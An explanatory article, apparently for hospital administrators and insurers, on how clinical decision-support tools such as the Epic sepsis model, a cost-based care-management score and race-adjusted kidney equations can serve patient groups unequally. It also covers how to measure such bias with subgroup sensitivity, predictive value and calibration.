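# How Bias in Clinical Decision-Support Systems Is Explained to Hospital Administrators and Insurers

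## What do administrators and insurers need to have explained?

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses patient data to score, flag or recommend something about a patient's care. In a government-funded survey, 71% of non-federal American hospitals reported using predictive models inside their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from the company that supplies their records, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Insurers use similar software to choose members for extra help and to decide what they will pay for.

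Some clinical decision-support tools serve certain groups of patients worse than others, and a doctor or nurse at the bedside is badly placed to notice. That responsibility falls to administrators (the executives, purchasers, safety officers and AI committee members responsible for a tool across a hospital) and to the insurers who pay for the care. They need different things explained than clinicians do, although people tend to use the word "explanation" for both.

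### How a score becomes an action

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs start to fail. Early treatment lowers the risk of death, so hospitals want a warning. The Epic Sepsis Model, now in its second version, is made by Epic Systems, an electronic health records vendor. Every 15 minutes, it uses 66 items from a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score exceeds it, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment.

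At any threshold, a tool misses some patients who have the condition and flags some who do not (false alarms). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both errors across 31,951 stays in a three-hospital network near Boston, while staff could not see the model's scores. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model gave advance warning of 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases and missed 399. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, was 62%. Only 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (the positive predictive value), or about six false alarms for every correct flag. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what ward staff experience, the ratio rose to 24 to one. A lower threshold would catch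 more of the 399 but set off more false alarms.

Health systems can also use scores to ration care. Many in the US run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and they use commercial software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. A missed patient is a sick person who isn't offered the programme, and a false alarm gives a scarce place to someone who needs it less. Both errors are hard to notice. Staff can see a missed sepsis patient deteriorate on the ward, but a patient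 who never gets a call from a care manager has no reason to know that a score was involved.

The third example shows no score. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool named AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to a large language model whenever the clinician completes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green requires nothing, yellow puts a bell on the screen that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The threshold for each colour is set by the wording of the model's instructions, so a purchaser who asks for it will receive several paragraphs of prose. Penda's staff added examples to the instructions so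 that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, then relaxed the standard for incomplete patient histories because early testing produced too many red alerts.

How much a system's advice affects patients depends on what clinicians do with it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, with no significant difference after adjustment. Similar models are now entering the records systems of large American hospitals.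 *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports the reactions of five health-system leaders to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's software.

### What each reader asks

A clinician who sees an alert wants to know why it went off for this patient. A good answer identifies something to check, such as a falling blood pressure or a laboratory result. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* gives the example of tools for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, where displaying the individual risk factors helped clinicians interpret the score and explain it to patients.

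An administrator has to decide whether to buy a tool or, since most hospitals get their models from their records vendor, whether to switch on one that came with the software. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, was holding off on the features in September 2026 and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight. Administrators face the same decision about old tools. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions of the sepsis model at four health systems and found the updated one better at every site. More than 100 organisations were still running the original in August 2025.

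Administrators also have to choose a threshold, and a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in that study needed thresholds of 14, 29, 37 and 35. If the University of Michigan, which needed 14, had used Emory Healthcare's 37, it would have caught fewer cases than expected. (Each site had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the thresholds come from slightly different models.) Explaining why one patient scored 31 does not help an administrator choose a threshold. The administrator needs local validation, a test of the tool on the hospital's own patients, with results for each threshold and subgroup, because an acceptable average can hide a subgroup for whom the tool fails.

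Administrators also worry about liability. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* includes the argument that it seems unfair to hold medical professionals accountable for harm from a tool whose reasoning they cannot inspect. If that is right, whoever chose the tool bears some of the responsibility and needs a record of what the developer disclosed and what the hospital tested.

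An insurer decides whether to pay for a patient's care and which members to offer help. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) describes a large commercial insurer that used an algorithm to find which of its Medicare Advantage members with chronic heart failure were likely to need a hospital stay, and then contacted those at high risk. When a tool's output contributes to a denial, the insurer has to be able to say whether that output is a sound medical reason in the member's case, and whether denials fall more heavily on some members for reasons unrelated to their health.

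Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the patient. The prediction is not polar when someone is deciding whether to take a statin, because both patient and doctor want an accurate estimate of heart risk. It is polar when someone hopes for a place in a care programme, because places are limited and the patient wants a high score, accurate or not. Paulus and Kent argue that an unbiased model is enough in the first situation, but that the second also raises the question of how to share whatever is scarce fairly. Coverage decisions seem to be of the second kind. Hospitals can use the same score for both kinds of decision, as when doctors use one estimate of kidney function to set a drug dose and to rank patients for a transplant. A purchaser should therefore ask which decisions the score will be used for, and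 ask again when somebody finds a new use for it.

*Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a systematic review of interview and other qualitative studies, separates health care managers from clinicians, developers, regulators and the public, but notes that most people belong to more than one group. A chief medical officer, for example, may also see patients. In at least some fields, researchers produce explanations that suit only the developers among these groups. Every study included in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review of AI that analyses patients' voices, had produced explanations for a highly technical audience.

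### Explanations and disclosure documents

Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* notes that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use "explainability" for several related ideas, so a vendor who promises an "explainable" product may mean any of three things.

An explanation of one output describes why the tool gave a particular patient a particular result. It may be a list of the variables that raised the score, a heat map over an X-ray, or the written reason that AI Consult attaches to its colour. An explanation of the whole model describes how it behaves in general, including which variables matter most across all patients and in which direction. A disclosure document, often called a model card, is the developer's written account of the tool's purpose, data, performance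 and limits. From 2025, US certification rules required a set list of such information for decision-support tools.

The care-management score illustrates the difference. Suppose a patient scores at the 60th percentile, well below the threshold for automatic enrolment. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, so an explanation of that one score would correctly list the patient's claims, perhaps a few clinic visits and no hospital stay. An explanation of the whole model would add, also correctly, that people with more claims tend to score higher, which sounds sensible. The decisive fact is that the label, the outcome the developers trained the model to predict, was the patient's future health care cost. A disclosure document that included this fact would give an alert administrator something to investigate, but the administrator would still need data on patients' actual health to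 learn whether this choice of label had done any harm.

### When a difference between groups is a bias

The model used cost as a proxy for medical need. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another one. Cost is a tempting choice because sicker people usually cost more and insurers already hold the figures, but access to care also affects cost. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a model that predicts spending ranks Black patients too low. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same automatic offer.

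Bias is a systematic error in a tool, or in its use, that leaves one group of patients worse served than another. Paulus and Kent use the term more narrowly, for problems of model design, data and sampling that make a model perform worse in a subgroup. The broader definition also covers a sound model that staff apply unevenly. A difference between groups does not by itself establish bias, because groups differ in what they need.

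By the published Boston rates, the sepsis model flagged about 35% of the stays of patients over 69 and about 1% of the stays of patients under 34. Much of that gap reflects need, since sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% of stays against 0.7%). But among patients who did develop sepsis, the model caught 67% of the older ones and 35% of the younger ones. Need cannot explain that difference, because everyone in the comparison had the condition. Only 54 young patients had sepsis, so the 35% could easily be 25% or 45%. The model also raised false alarms for nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis, against fewer than one in a hundred of the younger ones. Which group the tool serves worse depends partly on how one weighs missed cases against false alarms, and statisticians have several formal fairness measures that weigh them differently.

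The same model appears to detect sepsis about equally well in white and Black patients. Sepsis appeared in 3.9% of white patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays, and the model caught 63% and 60% of those cases respectively. An administrator might still ask how the study defined sepsis. Under its definition, which Epic's developers had also used, a case counted only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues, who used a related definition, acknowledge that it leaves out sepsis that was never treated. If staff were slower to suspect infection in one group, that group's untreated cases would be missing from both the training data and the audit, and the audit would find no disparity. Neither study gives evidence that this happened, but their data could not have revealed it. This is why Paulus and Kent say that recognising a biased label takes outside knowledge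 of how the records were made.

### Why the question belongs to the institution

A purchasing decision affects every patient the tool scores. In August 2025, 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations were running the second version of the sepsis model, so a single choice of product or threshold covered seven or eight hospitals on average.

A single clinician also can't see a pattern across groups. In the Boston network, the model missed about 35 young patients with sepsis in eleven weeks, spread over three hospitals and all their shifts. A doctor who met one of them would have seen an unlucky case. Bias in language models is even harder to notice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description,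 and the recommendations changed with the description. A clinician sees only one version and has no other to compare it with, so the advice may look reasonable.

Institutions also cannot count on staff to report the problems they do notice. When a European university hospital expanded a language-model assistant in its records system from a 28-doctor pilot to 1,028 users, the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring as well. Checks for bias were patchy in 2024. Among US hospitals that used predictive models, 57% told the survey that they had checked all or most of them for bias, and 17% that they had checked some or a few. Another 21% did not know, and the person answering was typically the chief information officer.

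## What is the evidence that clinical algorithms treat groups of patients unequally?

Developers usually keep their algorithms secret, so outside researchers rarely see what data went into a tool, what score came out and what then happened to the patient. The evidence of bias therefore comes from a fairly small number of tools that somebody has examined closely. In some of them, the developers had trained the model to predict the wrong thing. In others, the bias came from how the tool used a patient's race, from poor records, or from what staff did with the result.

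### A label that stood in for illness

The care-management score is the best documented case, because Obermeyer and his co-authors had the insurance claims used by the model, its scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* used records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at one academic hospital.

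The two groups had similar risk scores, with the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

Group averages can hide a lot, so the researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. A score that means the same thing for everyone should satisfy a simple condition. Write R for the score and H for the patient's health in the year that the score is meant to predict. Then

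E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

or, in words, among people with any given score, Black and white patients should turn out to be equally sick on average.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score across the scale, not only at the threshold for automatic enrolment, where the gap was one chronic condition. The gap also appeared in laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on a doctor having recorded a diagnosis. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

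The researchers then compared patients' costs instead of their health, and the difference nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model therefore predicted cost, its training target, accurately for both groups. A vendor who tested it against cost could have truthfully reported that it showed almost no racial bias.

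Annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less was spent on hospital surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. The researchers point to difficulties with transport, work and childcare, as well as doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' trust in doctors. The model did not have data on race, but the gap in spending was enough to produce the unequal result.

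To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile in the third of the data they had held out for testing.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients' share of the top group | Share of all costs that the top group accounts for | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
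|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group that would get automatic enrolment. The illness model finds fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money, but this drawback is smaller than it looks. According to the researchers, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and the illness model did about as well on those avoidable costs as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%).

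The study's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase in the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5% if the disparity were removed. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally sick. The simulation relied on which conditions the patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7% is probably the better guide to what a hospital would gain by getting its vendor to change the label.

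The researchers then took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 this was still an experiment, and the paper describes a wider release as a goal. The manufacturer's choice of cost was not unusual. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools of this type by how well they predicted spending.

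### The kidney equation

Unlike the care-management model, the equations that American laboratories used for about two decades to estimate kidney function included race, and researchers have measured the harm in years of waiting.

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure it by injecting a marker and tracking how fast it leaves the body, but this is too slow and costly for everyday care. Laboratories therefore estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A result below 60 (in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size) suggests chronic kidney disease. Once it falls to about 20, a patient can join the waiting list for a transplant.

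An equation published in 1999 to estimate kidney function from blood creatinine included race, raising the estimate for every Black patient by 21%. A successor raised it by 16%. The stated reason was that Black people have more muscle on average, which would raise creatinine without any kidney problem. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception with no evidence behind it. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, instead give the statistical reason that Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine than others at the same measured GFR. Both accounts may be right, because the difference could be real in the research samples even if muscle mass is a bad explanation for it, or one that doesn't hold for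 many of the patients whose estimates were adjusted.

If a patient's estimate would be 18 without the adjustment, adding 16% raises it to 20.9, and the patient no longer qualifies for the list even though their kidneys are no healthier. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated how long such delays could last. They took 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, whom an earlier project had followed for almost ten years on average, and recalculated their yearly results with and without the adjustment. Among those who started above 20, the median time to fall below it was 13.9 years with the adjustment and 12.0 years without. Another 127 people would have fallen below 20 during the study without the adjustment. These results cover only eligibility, and a patient who qualifies still needs a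 doctor to make the referral.

Deleting the adjustment looks like the obvious repair, and some hospitals did just that. Inker and her colleagues tested this option, along with an equation that they had fitted afresh without race, on 4,050 people whose kidney function had been directly measured. About one in seven of them was Black. The typical errors, in the same units as the GFR, were these:

| Equation | Black participants | All other participants | Gap between the groups |
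|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, race included (the old standard) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| The same equation with the race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New creatinine equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, race included | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

Judged by the last column, the new creatinine equation is more than twice as unequal as the one it replaced, but its errors run in the opposite direction. The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and referral. The new one makes their kidneys look a little worse than they are and everyone else's look a little better. An estimate that is too high delays a patient's place in a queue, while one that is too low may lead to too small a dose of a drug that is dosed by kidney function.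 An administrator would therefore have kept the old equation based on the size of the gap alone, but dropped it based on the transplant list alone.

The effect of removing the adjustment also depends on kidney function. Removing it gave poor results among Inker's participants, whose average GFR of 76 was far above the transplant range. Zelnick and colleagues had direct measurements for 311 Black patients with GFRs between 15 and 45, who were nearing a transplant. For these patients, removing the adjustment made the estimates more accurate, shifting them from 3.1 too high to 1.7 too low.

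A better measurement can make much of this choice unnecessary. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys filter. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both cystatin C and creatinine were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, with smaller gaps between the groups. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled results from several studies and found that equations using cystatin C alone were off by an average of 0.5 for Black participants and 0.1 for others. For creatinine equations, the error among Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the equation and the study.

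Studies don't fully agree on how accurate these equations are. In Zelnick's cohort, the cystatin C equation overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points, which was worse than the race-adjusted creatinine equation. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found no sign that the cystatin equations were less accurate for any ethnic group, but the new American creatinine equation was less accurate in black than in white people. Removing the ethnic adjustment from the older equations caused no significant loss of accuracy in black people in that study. The same adjustment may therefore affect accuracy by several points in one population and very little in another.

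The choice of equation also affects who is diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. Removing the race adjustment from the old formula would raise the proportion of Black adults in the US classed as having the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. Some of them would be treated earlier, while others would receive a diagnosis that a direct measurement of kidney function would not support.

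### Giving back the waiting time

The US transplant network required hospitals to use the race-free creatinine equation for transplant candidates from July 2022. It then did something unusual, which was to correct past decisions as well as future ones. Under a policy that took effect on 5 January 2023, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, hospitals had to go through their waiting lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had disadvantaged. In practice, staff searched old laboratory records for the first date on which the patient would have qualified under a race-free estimate. (HRSA is the federal health agency that publishes the policy.)

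Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect among 181,314 transplant candidates (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). They used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a fixed date. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, by a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began and then fell at the same pace, which suggests that something other than the policy caused the decline.

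Correcting some patients' waiting times does not seem to have pushed others back, perhaps because the total number of transplants was growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate rose over the study period and remained highest for white patients. By June 2025, 7,484 people with corrected waiting times had received a kidney, but some of them would have received one anyway, so this number does not measure the policy's effect. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, adds that transplant rates rose both for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined after.

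Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra time from the correction, which surprised Khazanchi. He told the newspaper that some may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and so had no early test results, and that some transplant centres may have had more staff to search old files than others. Results from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago support the idea that records were the obstacle. The national list marked 274 patients there as candidates for a correction, and Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 received one. Another 104 had no usable laboratory results in the hospital's system, and the rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died. Among the 109, the median gain was 1.7 years and the largest was 21. Other single centres have reported success rates of 26% and 54%.

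Patients whose earlier care was scattered or absent were therefore harder to compensate. To compensate patients harmed by a biased tool, a hospital needs the tool's old inputs as well as its old scores, and it may have neither for the patients who had received the least care.

### When it helps a model to know a patient's race

The kidney equation became the standard example in a wider argument. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) examined diagnostic algorithms and guidelines that "correct" their results for race, and warned that they may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minority patients. The evidence does not justify the conclusion many people drew, that race should be removed from clinical algorithms altogether. Obermeyer is among those who have argued against it.

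In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) built two models of ten-year colorectal cancer risk, one with race and one without. They used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which drew its participants from community health centres in 12 states, according to MDedge's *Race Adjustments in Algorithms Boost CRC Risk Prediction*. Family history of the disease is one of the most useful predictors, but doctors and clinics record it less reliably for Black patients. Including race improved the predictions and raised the proportion of Black participants in the high-risk group.

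Suppose, for example, that 20 in every 100 patients of each race have a family history of colorectal cancer, and that their risk is 6%, while everyone else's is 2%. The records show all 20 of the white patients' family histories but only 10 of the Black patients'. Among patients with no recorded family history, the white patients have a risk of 2%, but the Black patients have an average risk of about 2.4%, because 10 of the 90 have an unrecorded family history. With equal numbers of each group, a model that does not use race would give everyone with a blank record the same estimate, about 2.2%, which is too low for the Black patients. If the threshold for an early colonoscopy were 2.3%, no Black patient with a blank record would be offered one. A model that includes race can estimate each group's risk separately.

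In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues built four models of the risk that cancer would return after surgery, using data from 4,230 patients. The models that explicitly considered race and ethnicity predicted better for minority patients and did better on several measures of fairness.

These findings are consistent with the harm from the kidney equation. The kidney adjustment made Black patients appear healthier, which delayed their care, while the colorectal adjustment raised their estimated risk, which brought care forward. The reasons for adjusting also differed. Zink and her colleagues could identify the defect in the records that race compensated for. In the kidney equation, race stood in for a bodily difference that nobody had measured in the individual patient, and a cystatin C blood test could have supplied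 much of the missing information.

Even a justified race adjustment has drawbacks. Race is a crude category, which the patient reports in some records and a clinician guesses in others, and the kidney equation treated it as Black or not Black. If clinics began to record family history properly for Black patients, an adjustment that compensates for poor records would start to overstate their risk. Paulus and Kent argue that including race in non-polar predictions improves decisions for all groups when it carries information that the other variables lack. For polar predictions, such as those used to ration a scarce treatment, allocating partly by race raises the same fairness problems as it would outside medicine, however accurate the model.

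A purchaser who is told that race was removed from a tool's data still needs to ask how the removal affected bias. When the California Department of Justice (2026) asked hospitals in the state about their tools, some replied that they had removed race or other identifying details from the data, but none of these hospitals reported having checked the effect on bias.

### Diagnoses that nobody made

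Gaps in the records can distort the label as well as the inputs. A model that detects disease is trained on recorded diagnoses, and people who see doctors more often get more diagnoses. Paulus and Kent give the example of a model that selects people for cancer screening. Doctors find more cases of some cancers, such as thyroid and breast cancer, when they look harder for them, so wealthy communities have inflated rates. A model trained on those rates would recommend even more screening for the people who already get the most, and the new diagnoses would then confirm its predictions.

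Paulus and Kent's other example concerns intensive care, where a prediction of death can influence a decision to stop treatment. If a model is trained on data from many hospitals, some of which treat patients less aggressively or less well, it may assign a higher risk of death to the kinds of patients those hospitals see. Staff elsewhere may then withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, and more of them will die. Paulus and Kent offer these as mechanisms to look for and do not measure how often they occur. The sepsis model has a similar problem, because its developers counted only cases that a clinician had suspected and treated.

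Bias from missed diagnoses is harder to establish than bias from a cost label. Obermeyer and his co-authors could check the care-management score against blood tests that most patients had taken. To show that a model has learned from missed diagnoses, researchers have to find patients who had the disease but weren't diagnosed, and the hospital's own records don't identify them.

### What staff do with the score

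A hospital can also use a reasonable prediction in a harmful way. The University of California, San Francisco used an algorithm to identify patients likely to miss an appointment, so that the clinic could book a second patient into the same slot. According to the California Department of Justice, the algorithm led the clinic to double-book poorer and marginalised patients more often than others. The university itself reported the bias.

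The model may have been accurate, since people with unreliable transport or without paid time off may well miss more appointments. But when a double-booked patient does turn up, two people compete for one slot, and the patient who struggled hardest to get there has a rushed visit or a long wait. The department attributes the problem partly to biased labels, but its own account also says that the output reflected existing inequalities, which seems to me a more useful description. Whether a patient missed an appointment is fairly clear. The clinic chose how to respond, and it could have used the same list to decide whom to telephone the day before or who needed a lift.

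Paulus and Kent call a prediction "negatively" polar when a high score leads to something the patient would rather avoid, and their examples include involuntary commitment and quarantine. Double-booking is a mild example. An administrator can often reverse this effect without changing the model, by using a high score to offer help instead of imposing a burden. The double-booking case is good evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how large the problem is, because there is no published count of the patients affected.

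Doctors in the care-management programme reviewed the patients whom the biased score referred to them, but they left nearly all of the disparity in place. They did so even though they knew their patients and had no instruction to follow the score. The patients who ended up in the programme were 19.2% Black. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

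### Language models

A language model that comments on a doctor's notes has no single label and often no score, so researchers can't compare groups of patients at equal scores. Instead, they change only the description of the patient and see whether the advice changes. Any consistent difference in the advice must come from the description. Omar and colleagues did this with their 1,000 emergency cases.

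A June 2025 study of psychiatric cases, led by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai and cited by the California Department of Justice, also found that models' recommendations differed when a patient's race was mentioned. Two leading models recommended medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race, but not when it did. Another model suggested guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to make a person's decisions, in depression cases where the patient's race was explicit. The researchers attributed this to bias in the text the models had learned from.

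These results are worrying in a way that a skewed risk score is not, because the advice comes with fluent clinical reasons. But they are weaker evidence of harm, because the cases were written for a test and no patient received the treatment. They also do not show how often clinicians would have followed the advice. In the Nairobi clinics that used AI Consult, clinicians fully followed about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed. Nor can a hospital judge how common the problem is from a handful of examples, particularly since a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

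Newer models have replaced the ones that both teams tested, and there is no good reason to assume that the newer ones have the same faults or that they are free of them. The method still applies, and it is cheap. A hospital that is about to switch on an assistant in its records system can take a few hundred of its own anonymised notes, alter the patient's race, housing situation or type of insurance, and count how often the recommendation changes. It should also run the unaltered notes several times to learn how much the answers vary by chance. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the underlying model, which may happen without any change in the product's name.

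### How far the evidence reaches

The effect on disparities varies by algorithm. The cost label widened an existing disparity, while adding race to a colorectal cancer model narrowed one. The sepsis model in the Boston network caught about the same proportion of cases in Black and white patients. These findings can't be used to estimate what share of clinical tools are biased, because researchers study the tools they can get access to rather than a random sample, and a striking disparity is easier to publish than an even result.

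*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies in which researchers tried to reduce bias in a clinical algorithm. About 85% reported that their method worked, meaning that it improved some measure of fairness between groups. All 35 studies used past records, and none evaluated its method in clinical use. Gadhoumi and colleagues also describe a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which covered several such methods and noted that the results were hard to quantify or to apply more broadly.

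The studies also differ in how they handle race. In four, researchers removed race or another protected characteristic from the model, and in five they added one. Only three changed the outcome the model predicted, although this was the fix that worked in the best-documented case.

Gadhoumi and colleagues deliberately ended their search at November 2022, before language models spread through health care, so their conclusions concern older tools. The kidney policy stands out because, after hospitals changed the equation and corrected the waiting list, researchers counted transplants among real patients, including those who might have lost out.

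The research also covers some groups of patients much more than others. Of the 35 studies, 28 dealt with racial or ethnic bias, eight with sex or gender and six with age. A hospital can find methods, precedents and comparison figures for checking whether its tools serve Black patients worse, but it will find much less published work if it is worried about its younger patients, as the Boston network might be after seeing its sepsis results.

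## Which figures show whether a tool serves some groups worse?

A hospital that finds no published research on its younger patients can test the tool on its own records. The calculation needs only a few counts for each group, but the results are harder to interpret because the same tool can look biased against a group on one measure, fair on another and biased in the group's favour on a third.

A hypothetical tool estimates each patient's risk of a condition and flags anyone at 20% or above. It has scored 10,000 patients, and the hospital has since learned which of them had the condition.

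| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Patients flagged | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Flagged correctly | 560 | 180 | 740 |
| Missed cases | 240 | 220 | 460 |
| False alarms | 640 | 120 | 760 |

### What each measure detects

Across all patients, the tool catches 740 of 1,200 cases, a sensitivity of 62%. It catches 70% of the cases in group A but only 45% in group B, so it misses more than half of the group B patients who have the condition. The overall figure is closer to group A's because two-thirds of the cases are in that group, so a vendor who reports only the total hides most of the problem.

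The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags. It is 8.9% in group A (640 of 7,200) and 7.5% in group B (120 of 1,600). It reflects harm to people who are well, such as unnecessary scans or antibiotics.

Positive predictive value reflects the same false alarms from the staff's perspective, as the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 47% in group A and 60% in group B. When most flags for a group are wrong, staff may start to ignore the correct ones too. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as alert fatigue.

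The tool seems to work better for group B on this measure, but a high positive predictive value can be a bad sign. The tool may be flagging group B's patients only when they are obviously ill, much as Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for care management. Or the condition may simply be more common in group B. Calibration can often distinguish these explanations, but positive predictive value alone can't.

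A tool is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. In each group, about 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 15% should have the condition. A quick check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cases. Suppose the predicted risks add up to 800 cases in group A, which had 800, and to 280 in group B, which had 400. The tool has understated group B's risk by 30%. If it does so evenly, a group B patient whose true risk is 25% gets an estimate of 17.5% and falls below the threshold, which would account for many of the missed cases.

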